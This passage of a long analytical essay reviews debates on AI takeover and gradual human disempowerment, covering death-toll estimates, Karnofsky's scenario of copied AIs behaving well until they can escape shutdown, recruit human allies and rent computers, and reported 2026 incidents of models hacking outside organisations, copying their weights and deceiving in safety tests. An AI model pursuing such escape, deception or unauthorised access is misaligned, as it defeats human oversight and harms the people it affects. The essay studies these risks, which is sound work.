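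The second cause is an AI that wants people dead, or wants to do something to them that amounts to killing them. People feature heavily in training, so an AI could develop an odd preference about them. Greenblatt gives this a 4% chance of causing extinction. The third is the takeover itself, which he gives a 5% chance of causing extinction if industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone. The three figures add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of humanity killed is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

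This calculation depends mostly on the 85%. A reader on Redwood Research's site agreed with much of the reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even slightly at no more than 10 to 15%. He gave 1% to preferences from training, 1% to trade with humans who had solved alignment, and 5 to 10% to aliens. He thought an AI would care about people for their own sake only if alignment went very well, in which case there would probably be no takeover.

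Greenblatt doesn't work out what would follow from a lower figure, but a simplified version of his calculation gives an estimate. It assumes that every AI without a small motive kills everyone, and that the other two causes could still lead to extinction in the remaining cases. If *m* is the chance of a small motive, the chance of extinction is 1 − *m* × 0.96 × 0.95. With *m* at 85%, this is close to his answer.

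| Chance of a small motive | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 22% | 50% |
| 35% | 68% | 79% |
| 15% | 86% | 91% |

Someone who accepts Greenblatt's 35% for an AI that cares for its own reasons, but who gives no weight to trade, would end up roughly in the middle row. The bottom row is probably a little too grim, because an AI with no motive to keep people alive might still leave some alive by accident. If only three fifths of the takeovers without effective protection ended in extinction, as in Greenblatt's figures for industrial expansion, the chance of extinction in that row would be about 57%, which is still higher than the chance of survival.

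So an estimate of one half is much less stable than it looks, and it depends heavily on trade with beings that nobody has detected. Greenblatt became slightly more pessimistic after publishing. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to about 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%.

### Whether an AI would keep people as they are

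Soares had already told Christiano that he expected an AI that cared a little about people to replace them with an optimised imitation, and the two argued about this at length later in 2023. Soares thinks that if humans met a young alien species and could grant its wishes, leave it alone or change how it developed, they would teach the aliens the meaning of friendship. If even kind humans would remake the creatures they wanted to help, an AI with stranger values would presumably remake people more drastically.

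Christiano thinks this makes kindness sound harder than it is. Someone who tries to help a creature and finds that it hates the help will usually try something else. Giving people their ideal future takes a very detailed understanding of them, but noticing that they don't want to die takes much less. That seems right for a helper who pays attention to what people say they want, but it is less reassuring about an AI that likes some feature of humanity and wants more of it.

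Soares said the exchange had shifted him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep existing people and warp them instead of killing them. He also wasn't sure he would put the chance that people end up dead above 90%.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as dying. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes them into someone extremely different without their informed consent. An AI that rewired everyone's brain to approve of it would cause extinction by this definition, so the estimate already covers Soares's altered humanity. That outcome is still a reason to doubt the 85%, which has to be the chance that an AI would want to keep people alive in a form they would accept.

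### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin makes a different objection in a 2026 reply on LessWrong. He expects superintelligence to kill either relatively few people or everyone, with very little in between. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back desperately. They would either defeat the AI before it became too strong or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low while they function, but once they fail, deaths can rise very quickly. Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle produce a crash that half the passengers survive.

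He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh human lives against galaxies. He says that when current systems have defied people, they have often lapsed into a delusional or malicious persona, and that a superintelligence with the same weakness might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence leaves nobody alive or only a tiny fraction of people in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures cover all futures with superintelligence, including those with no takeover. If AI does take over, he expects about 89% of people to die, whereas Greenblatt expects half to die.

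Levin's 89% seems to depend on what he counts as a takeover. If the middle group loses half its people on average, the expected deaths are 29 + 4 = 33 points, which is 89% of the 37 points in the two deadlier groups. This calculation counts every future with few deaths as a future without a takeover. But Greenblatt's definition also includes takeovers that kill few people. If those made up 20 of the remaining 63 points, the expected deaths in a takeover would fall to 33 out of 57, or 58%. Much of the gap between Levin and Greenblatt could therefore come from how likely each thinks it is that an AI takes all power without killing many people.

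An average death toll of one half is compatible with Levin's all-or-nothing view, since a coin toss between no deaths and extinction has the same average. Greenblatt does give more weight to outcomes in between, estimating that 35% of people die on average in the takeovers that humanity survives. Levin's point about resistance is a reasonable objection to that, but it is weaker if the AI already holds effectively all power and moves people into shelters before it damages the oceans. MacAskill, commenting on Hutchinson's thread, was more optimistic than either of them. He put the chance that the human species lasts beyond 2100, if it loses power to AI, at perhaps 80% or more.

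### What survivors' lives might be like

The best case in these arguments is close to what Matolcsi asks for. The AI would leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years and step in only to stop them from destroying themselves or building another dangerous AI. People could have children, run their towns and argue about politics much as they do now, but they could never overrule the AI or settle other star systems.

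With a weaker motive, the AI might keep people alive without preserving the world around them. Survivors could spend their lives in shelters on a dead planet. Or the AI might scan their brains and run the copies on a computer, which Greenblatt thinks could take as little as a trillionth of its resources. He counts a copy as a survivor if the person would accept the change after thinking it over. Soares expects most people to regard the destruction of their bodies as death, whatever happens to the copy afterwards. Greenblatt says that counting every upload without informed consent as a death would barely change his totals.

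An AI that takes more interest in people could be worse to live under. In an online answer to readers of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that satisfies every wish people seem to have, including those for spite and revenge, and so fills the world with cruelty. They also imagine one that lets humanity grow and change but keeps nudging it towards the AI's own strange tastes. One of Christiano's critics worried that an AI with a trillionth's worth of kindness might have just as much of other human traits, such as enjoying power over others or the suffering of enemies, and said he might prefer to die. Christiano accepts that an AI could have preferences that conflict with ours, but he sees little in how developers train these systems that would produce spite.

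Most of the people in this debate would consider a takeover a disaster even if the survivors were free and comfortable. Christiano says that a world under AI rule may not be objectively terrible, but he cares about humanity building an excellent civilisation, and a takeover would end its control over whether that happens. Greenblatt expects the rest of the universe to be put to much worse uses. Yudkowsky and Soares say that confining happy humans to a terrarium would still be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, because people could have filled the stars with life. Matolcsi, who would give up several planets to save a doomed Earth somewhere else, sympathises with that view.

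The judgement may be less common outside this group. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a December 2025 online survey about artificial general intelligence, about 80% of the 21 readers who answered did not count disempowerment as doom.

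## The view that control would be lost gradually, without a takeover

Yudkowsky, Christiano and Greenblatt disagree about what a misaligned AI would do with people after seizing power. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that people could lose their power without any AI seizing it. In this passive kind of loss of control, people and organisations choose AI over humans for one task after another as it improves, and human influence shrinks each time. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML is titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In October 2026 CBS News presented the idea to a general audience as "the AI doom scenario you've never heard of".

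### Why institutions have served people

Governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs staff. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence is much of the reason institutions continue to serve people's interests, and that AI could remove it.

The economy is the simplest case. Suppose an AI worker does a job as well as a person but costs $1,000 a month instead of $5,000. With $10,000 a month, a company that keeps one human can pay for six workers, while a rival that uses only AI can pay for ten. The rival can charge less and take the first company's customers, even if neither owner wants people out of work. The same pressure applies to managers, because a company that waits for a human to approve each decision is slower than one that doesn't. People who lose their wages also lose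 most of their say in what the economy produces.

A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to make sure its citizens are represented. One reader of the argument compared such a state to countries rich in natural resources. A government that depends on skilled workers has to pay for schools and roads, but one with gold near its ports can manage without them. Strikes and protests also lose their force once AI runs the offices and the police. Politicians might still sign the laws, but AI systems would draft, interpret and carry them out.

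A group whose beliefs led it to stop farming or raising children would die out or lose to its neighbours, so the cultural beliefs that lasted were mostly compatible with keeping people alive and productive. If AI does the work and produces most of the news, art and companionship, harmful beliefs could spread without that check.

Each of these losses makes the others harder to resist. People without incomes have less money for political campaigns, and a state that doesn't need them has less reason to protect their incomes. AI also gives the state more influence over culture, which could make it harder for people to organise. Kulveit's follow-up essay, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), argues that critics keep expecting some other part of society to solve the problem. An economist might expect the government to share out the profits, for instance, while a political scientist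 expects public opinion to force it to.

The argument probably overstates how much institutions depend on people being useful. One reader of that essay asked why modern economies already support so many people who cost more than they contribute. Another reader replied that contributors care about the people they support, who are often their relatives. This concern protects people who don't contribute, but it depends on the contributors being human and having some influence over where the money goes.

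### Christiano's earlier version

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a similar decline. It starts from the fact that it is easier to get what you can measure. Trial and error can find the message that persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't show whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. It is also easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, or to increase someone's wealth on paper than their control over resources. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search through far more strategies than people can.

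A police force that AI runs to reduce complaints might do so at first by preventing crime, but eventually by hiding its failures and intimidating the people who complain. Investors might own shares in increasingly profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is changing the world.

In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", people notice such problems for a while and choose better measures. As the system grows more complicated, choosing the measures becomes too hard for people, so they hand that job to AI, which again pursues something easy to measure. In the end the AI systems collectively oppose any large attempt at reform. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People do get richer for some time, so even well-informed people disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment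 when everyone agrees that something is.

Christiano's version depends on a failure of alignment, because the AI systems pursue a measure of what people want instead of the thing itself. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that humans could lose their influence even if each AI did roughly what its developer wanted, because competition would still displace people. Christiano also thought the gradual loss could end in a sudden takeover. In the second half of his essay, some AI systems seek influence for themselves and behave well until a war or a cyberattack leaves people too weak to recover.

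### Losing control that no AI gains

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can lose control of something without an AI gaining it. It defines control as the ability to set goals you could plausibly achieve, and then reliably achieve them. A farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook lacks this control, because he still goes hungry. Humanity would likewise lose control of its food supply if automated trading and delivery systems disrupted it beyond repair, even if no AI had any plan for the food.

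They list four things that control requires. People must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which cyberneticists call requisite variety. And the parts of any system they rely on must have goals that fit well enough with the whole.

The earlier stories fail these requirements in different ways. In Christiano's police example, citizens can no longer tell how much crime there is, which damages the loop at its first step. A state that stops needing its citizens has goals that no longer fit with theirs. A culture that taught people not to want any influence would damage their ability to set goals, and they might not experience that as a loss.

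A drawback of the definition is its breadth. Chin and colleagues say that AI far below superintelligence can cause a loss of control in their sense, and that such losses have long been possible. They stress that people can lose control of something minor while keeping control of what matters more, and that one group can keep control while another loses it. Their framework is therefore more useful for explaining how people lose control than for judging how bad the loss is.

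### Whether aligned AIs would prevent it

The main objection to Kulveit's argument is that some humans would keep power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) agrees that people would stop earning wages, but argues that humans would still own the companies and computers and so receive the profits. If AIs earned money of their own, governments could tax more than half of it. People with money would also still decide which films, ideas and AI companions sold well.

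Davidson finds it especially hard to see how those at the top would lose power. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If alignment worked, truthful, superintelligent advisers would warn these people that they were about to lose everything, and the group would be small enough to agree on how to prevent it. He expects extreme concentration of power instead. He guesses that a future in which alignment works and everyone still loses power is a tenth as likely as either that concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

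Kulveit replied that owning a share of the whole economy in the way this requires would be difficult. He also thinks that presidents and chief executives have much less freedom than Davidson's argument assumes, since they spend much of their time serving the institutions they nominally lead. In another exchange about the paper, he imagined asking an AI adviser whether humanity was losing its influence. The adviser says yes and explains that the government would have to be massively reformed. It then offers mental health advice and declines to help with the reform, because destabilising the government is illegal.

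Another defender of the paper imagined two teams of humans and AIs, of which only the more powerful survives the week. Team A tells its AIs to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. Team A wins, but its humans are no longer in power. A sceptic answered that if alignment is solved, Team B's AIs can compete just as hard and let the humans decide later how to use what they win. Keeping those humans alive in the meantime would cost little, since food for everyone on Earth takes about 1% of the world's output.

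The two sides eventually traced much of their disagreement to whether keeping AIs loyal would slow developers down once or repeatedly. If researchers can solve the problem once, a careful team loses perhaps a month and then competes on equal terms. If every new generation of AI needs slow and expensive checks, teams that skip them gain an advantage each time. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Wiblin in a podcast interview that competition would create a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned with them. He also doubts that governments would let citizens have AIs capable of organising an effective protest.

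Davidson found one version of the argument more convincing than he had expected. In it, about 20 leading companies sell AIs that are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power, and using them gives people an advantage over their neighbours. Customers come to prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the long-term danger. They also adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing, such as that an AI has as much right as anyone to spend resources on paperclips. Some people still buy truthful AIs and pass on their warnings, but the others treat these as an attack on their status.

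*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for patterns of disempowerment in real chatbot use, suggests how a gradual loss of control might begin. People will probably compete with other people who use AI assistants before they compete with independent AIs. If people with assistants do better work than people alone, but that work drifts away from human values, important economic and cultural work will drift with it. The paper doesn't treat every case of deferring to an AI as disempowerment, or as a problem.

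Davidson's objection seems right as a reply to the claim that every human would lose power, at least if alignment works well. But it is much less reassuring for the vast majority of people, who would not own the AIs. A person with no wages, no useful vote and no way to strike has lost about as much influence if thirty people own the AIs as if nobody controls them.

### Power, recovery and deaths in the gradual version

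Humans could lose all power even if every parliament, court and company board kept meeting. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could keep formal authority while losing effective influence. They score human agency from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). Even if the score falls near zero, disempowerment is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

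Removing an off switch is one way to lose that chance. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* (2025), by a researcher whom four of the paper's six authors mentored, assumes that engineers know how to build powerful AIs that shut down when asked. It still finds eight ways for the loss to become permanent. People might give up the off switch because they think AIs have moral rights or would make worthy successors. A legislature might give AIs a right not to be shut down, perhaps in a constitution that nobody can amend. Society might depend on the systems so heavily that stopping them would be catastrophic. Or any organisation that used its off switch might lose to those that never did. Everyone would then need to agree to stop together, but each would gain by letting the others stop first.

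The same essay accepts that automated organisations could run the world for any length of time without the loss of control being permanent, as long as people could still agree to shut them down. This would make it very hard for people living at the time to tell whether the loss had become permanent.

Davidson expects a gradual loss of control to be easier to reverse than a takeover, because people would have time to understand it and could use AI to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out protest, conflict and changes in public attitude, any of which could slow or reverse the decline. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth and unopposed, though Jedlička expects serious social conflict, which might not end with people back in control. People may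 also have less time than "gradual" suggests. One reader of Kulveit's essay thought the process could take anywhere from a few months to several years.

The number of deaths could range from none to everyone. The mechanism doesn't require an AI to kill anybody, and in Christiano's version many people are better off for years. Kulveit and colleagues still call the risk existential, because human flourishing takes substantial resources, which institutions might stop providing once they no longer need people. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects this kind of decline by default even if alignment is solved, and doubts that humans would survive it for long. But a reader of Kulveit's essay couldn't see how everyone would die if alignment were solved, since a few people would still control a great deal.

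After a takeover, people's survival might depend on whether the AI cared slightly about them. If control were lost gradually, it would depend on whether anyone who owned resources kept paying to support people who produced nothing. As the economy grew, supporting them would take a smaller share of output, so any owner who cared about them at all could afford to do it. The danger would be greatest before then, while supporting people still cost enough that a country doing so would fall behind one that didn't.

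Some people in the industry already regard a comfortable version of this future as a good result. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone building AI at a large company who expects an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He said he would prefer something else, but that this was much better than everyone dying. That is hard to dispute if we compare only the number of deaths, but people could not reverse either outcome.

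## Whether people could resist, survive or regain control

A more hopeful view is that people would stop a hostile AI before it caused the worst harm, or would outlast it. More than eight billion people are spread across the world, some in remote places that an army would have little reason to visit. Changing the physical world is slow, because even a perfectly designed factory needs concrete, machinery and months of building. An AI without money, weapons or workers would have to get them from people with good reasons to refuse, however clever it was. Other AIs might obstruct it. Its early failures would also give governments a chance to respond before a more capable system tried again.

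Being numerous and dispersed protects people mainly from extinction, and much less from losing power. A few thousand survivors in remote valleys would have no say over what an AI did with the rest of the planet. Slow construction, rival AIs and early warnings matter more for whether people could keep or regain control.

### Whether an AI could kill everyone

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of AI and extinction in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would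 want to, and they didn't count disasters that left survivors.

The first of the three threats they examined was nuclear war. They think some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. There aren't enough warheads to hit everyone or to contaminate all the usable farmland.

The team was less reassuring about pandemics and couldn't rule out extinction by engineered disease. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI's main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves, because the societies that kept it running would already have begun to collapse.

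The third threat was a deliberate attempt to overheat the planet. Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the full report calls this a true extinction threat that could falsify the hypothesis, but says it is unclear how AI would help cause it.

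To cause extinction in any of these ways, an AI would need four things: extinction as an objective, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and the ability to keep going without human maintenance. Vermeer expects an AI lacking any of these to fail, but he thinks somebody could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

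The report also concludes that none of the three threats would plausibly cause extinction unless somebody intended it. That doesn't rule out the main scenarios from Soares and MIRI, in which an AI blocks the sun or overheats the planet with its factories without caring whether anyone dies. Such an AI would already control a huge industrial base, whereas the RAND scenarios mostly start in a world that people still run. The study is good evidence that killing everyone from that starting point would be very hard, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after a takeover.

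*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI could take control without killing many people. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after Germany bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the country. That figure excludes deaths in the preceding days of fighting, but including them wouldn't change the point much. Once an AI was in control, it could kill everyone by any means and over any length of time.

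A reader complained that the reply never describes a workable way to kill everyone. That complaint has some force as a defence of RAND's doubts about extinction. But the Rotterdam example is mainly about how people lose power, so it only has to show that people usually give up long before most of them are dead.

### Why forecasters doubted extinction

Many of the same doubts came up in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with good records of predicting mostly short-term political and economic events. The superforecasters' median estimate was a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the AI experts. The tournament counted any fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction, so these estimates cover some futures with survivors.

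The superforecasters also gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of humanity. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests they expected fewer than one in five such catastrophes to kill nearly everyone.

The most common reason their teams gave was that killing all but 5,000 people would be extraordinarily difficult. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand people belong to groups with no contact with the outside world. Another argued that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate the world's raccoons, because neither could threaten it. Even an AI whose goal was to turn everything into paperclips probably wouldn't search every small island for materials. Several countries' armed forces would also try to destroy the mines, robot factories and chip plants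 that a hostile AI was trying to seize.

The armed forces are a reason to expect effective resistance. The comparison with raccoons gives a bleak reason to expect survivors, since it applies only if people are too weak to matter. Living somewhere remote would give little protection from an AI that changed the temperature of the whole planet. Other forecasters in the tournament expected people to give AI control of critical systems because it would run them much more efficiently. That would leave the armed forces with less to defend.

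It is hard to know how much weight to give these forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives for sharing the best arguments, barely moved either side. One participating superforecaster thought that many of the others dismissed recent AI progress as hype. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in 2025. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a September 2025 follow-up, which found that both superforecasters and experts had radically underestimated AI progress.

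The superforecasters underestimated AI's abilities, but they could still be right about how hard people are to kill. In a survey after the tournament, they raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1% if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. On the same assumption, they put the chance of extinction by 2200 at 3%, and the experts raised their estimate for 2100 from 2% to 6%. So the superforecasters remained doubtful even when they assumed very capable AI. But nobody in the survey had to assume that people had lost control of it, so these numbers don't measure how severe that loss would be.

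### How human-level AIs could win by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI could defeat all of humanity combined without being cleverer than people. By "defeat" he meant that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He was arguing that AIs could have the power to do this, and left open how many people would die.

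His argument starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it afterwards. He imagined a system, built around 2036, that could do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. From a report by Ajeya Cotra he took two rough figures: 10³⁰ calculations to train the system, and 10¹⁴ calculations per second to run one copy. The same amount of computing that trained it could then run a single copy for

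10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.

A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years. The developer could instead run 300 million copies for one year. That number equals about 6% of the world's working-age population and is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. If the copies worked at human speed and never stopped, they would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time employees.

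The result depends on the two inputs. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be 30 million copies. Karnofsky chose figures that fit an early arrival and thought the report's central estimates would give more copies. One reader asked how a company that had spent 99% of its budget on training could afford to run the copies. Karnofsky replied that investors would probably invest at least as much again once the system had been shown to work, and that someone would soon have twice the computing power anyway.

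The first few hundred million AI copies could add to their number by earning money to rent more computers, or by finding ways to run more copies on the computers they already had. None would need to be better at its job than a highly paid scientist, software engineer or financial trader.

A large AI workforce would not be an army, though, and it would run on computers that people own. Karnofsky accepts that this would put the AIs at a disadvantage. He expects them to behave well most of the time, as a population does before a revolution, while they look for somewhere safe from shutdown. They might recruit human allies with money, threats or promises of good treatment later. The allies could rent computers and buy land in their own names, so the AIs' base would look like ordinary human property. By the time governments recognized the base's purpose, it might be dangerous enough that they hesitated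 to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

Restricting the number of AIs might not prevent this. If the world were full of computers that anyone could rent, a single escaped system might make a few copies of itself, earn money and expand. Karnofsky describes this situation using a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks that only a godlike machine could threaten humanity. Its weak point is the assumption that the AIs all work together against people, which Karnofsky states openly but leaves other essays to justify. When a reader asked why they would cooperate, he said there was no clear answer, but thought it reasonably likely that AIs from very similar training would share many goals. If they didn't share goals, the 300 million copies would form several smaller groups,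 some of which might help people.

The other difficulty is that people may have little time to respond. Karnofsky expects warning signs, but he points out that people in civil wars can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. Another reader replied that a civil war divides people, whereas nearly everyone would have a reason to unite against an AI takeover. That would help if people recognised the takeover, but they might not if the AI's base looked like a group of investors renting servers.

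### What comparisons with chess and aliens can show

Karnofsky compares the AIs in his scenario to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Yudkowsky used a more extreme version in a 2023 article for *Time*, asking readers to imagine an alien civilisation that thinks millions of times faster than people and starts out confined to computers. He also compared humanity to a ten-year-old playing chess against a top chess program, and to the 11th century fighting the 21st.

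Soares's imagined chess game against Magnus Carlsen shows that we can sometimes predict who will win without predicting how. But chess players start with the same pieces. Even Carlsen would lose to a competent amateur if he started with a king and two pawns. A new AI's position might be closer to that, since people would begin with nearly all the money, factories and weapons. Chess players can also see the whole board, while somebody planning a factory or a war often has to wait for an experiment or a shipment to find out whether the plan works. The comparison doesn't show how much intelligence can make up for a lack of resources, which is most of what the sceptics dispute.

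People in the 11th century were about as intelligent as people are now, so they would lose a war against the present because of their weapons. A modern engineer who arrived in 1066 with no tools would struggle to defeat anyone. The comparison supports the claim that technology wins wars, but an AI would still have to build that technology in a world that people controlled.

The alien civilisation is the most useful of the three comparisons because it corrects the picture of a single clever program sending emails. But it already contains much of the conclusion, since a civilisation has a large population with shared purposes. Karnofsky had to calculate the population and assume the shared purposes. None of the three comparisons shows what the winners would do with the losers.

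### Whether rival AIs would protect people

If no single AI could beat all the others, the balance of power among them might protect people. Some critics of the takeover argument think AIs in that position would usually do better by trading and obeying laws than by fighting. Taking over the world is risky, and an AI much more productive than people could become far richer than them by honest means. Robbing people would also weaken the property rights that protected each AI from the others. One critic compared people's position to that of the very old. Societies don't seize the wealth of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would worry about being next. AIs might have the same worry, since newer models would eventually make each of them obsolete.

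Under this arrangement, people could live on investments and pensions long after their work had lost its value. They might own a tiny share of everything and still be richer than they are today.

Opponents reply, much as Soares does, that people would eventually have nothing to bargain with. They also think weaker groups in history did badly when stronger groups wanted their resources, even if the stronger groups were rivals with one another.

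In the 1880s, for example, the European powers distrusted each other but agreed at a conference in Berlin on rules for claiming territory in Africa. No African ruler took part. The agreement reduced the danger of war between the powers but did nothing to protect the people whose land they were dividing. AIs could likewise respect each other's property but not human property. The argument from law works only if AIs would find it hard to exclude people without making each other feel unsafe. That might be true while human and AI property is thoroughly mixed, but it is less convincing if AIs can easily tell the two apart.

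Rivalry between powerful AIs could also lead to a war that kills enormous numbers of bystanders. But early competition might give people time to react before any AI was strong enough to win.

A balance of power would protect people much better if some of the powerful AIs were still working for them. Karnofsky's opinion that a balance wouldn't help applies to a world where the AIs collectively have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate against them. If a third of the computing power ran systems that reliably did what their owners asked, people would have powerful allies. If the balance were only among misaligned AIs, people might survive, and even live comfortably, but they would depend on agreements they couldn't enforce.

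### Whether the loss would last

The Netherlands surrendered to Germany days after being invaded in 1940 but was free again within five years. It recovered because Germany had not conquered Britain, the United States or the Soviet Union, whose armies then defeated Germany. If misaligned AIs held effectively all power, there would be no outside army to free humanity.

Human regimes also fall from within. Rulers grow old, their heirs quarrel, and the soldiers, clerks and farmers they depend on can refuse to work. AI rulers might have few of these weaknesses. They could copy themselves instead of ageing, and they could do without human workers once robots could maintain the power stations and make the chips. They might also be much better than any secret police at noticing a rebellion. These advantages are the main reason to think the loss of control could be permanent. One of the people behind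 the reply to RAND suggests an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

That seems too confident. An AI government that lasted for thousands of years would have to keep its copies and successors loyal to its original goals, which is a version of the alignment problem that people failed to solve. If it failed too, its successors might divide and fight. People wouldn't necessarily benefit, but the AI government might not last forever.

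People's best chance to resist would probably come early, while the AIs still needed them. The engineers who run the power grid could shut it down if enough of them knew what was happening and acted together. The AIs would want to prevent this, and could reward the engineers who stayed at work. A strike would become less effective as robotics improved and machines could do more of the engineers' work.

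A higher death toll could help or hinder recovery. If an AI released a disease before it could maintain itself, the RAND team thinks the infrastructure it relied on would almost certainly shut down as people died. The AI might destroy itself along with most of humanity, and the survivors would then have a chance to rebuild. But if 800,000 people were left and their numbers grew by 1% a year, they would need more than nine centuries to get back to eight billion. The RAND report warns that they would be much more vulnerable to natural disasters in the meantime.

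If the AI kept running, the same 800,000 people would be in a far worse position. They could hardly rebuild an advanced economy without the AI noticing, and it could stop them at any time, so their population could recover without them regaining any power.

### What AI systems had done by autumn 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at levels that would make it possible. A system would have to evade oversight, carry out long plans and survive attempts to shut it down, using these abilities together in the real world. Agents at the time lost track of longer tasks and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers. One model had copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers, but only in a laboratory.

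They also noted that the length of the tasks an agent could complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate it would nearly triple between February and December, so judgements of this kind quickly go out of date.

Evidence published soon afterwards was less reassuring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, drawing on access to the companies' most capable internal models. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. A minimal deployment is far short of a takeover, but it could be the first step in the scenario Karnofsky describes.

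In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three other organisations. These breaches happened while the companies were testing how well their models could hack. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that some observers played them down because people had disabled some of the guardrails. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that its models got onto the internet because somebody had set up the test environment incorrectly.

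The incidents are therefore weak evidence about whether an AI would seek power for itself, because the models had been instructed to break into something and broke into the wrong things. They also don't refute the February judgement about takeover, since an AI that does this is still far from being able to survive a determined attempt to shut it down. But Bengio and colleagues had relied partly on the observation that models misbehaving like this typically failed in basic ways or got caught, and that observation is now harder to rely on.

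Anthropic found its three cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review more than 141,000 test runs. The earliest dated from April, according to Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), and two of the organisations hadn't noticed anything. This is mixed evidence that early failures would lead to a response. One company's admission led another to look, and Anthropic urged other developers to do the same in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Meta reported a similar case in early August. But some of the failures had gone unnoticed for about three months, even though these models may not have been trying to hide.

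In August, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that a UK evaluation had found more failures, with agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models taking unauthorised actions online. By September, Anthropic's chief executive was among those calling for the industry to slow down.

Noticing a failure is also not enough if nobody has decided what to do about it. In another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They warned that containment might not work if an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone detected the danger. A company can usually contain an agent running on its own servers, but it would be much harder to contain one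 that had already copied itself to computers whose owners didn't know it was there.

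## How science fiction compares with what researchers expect

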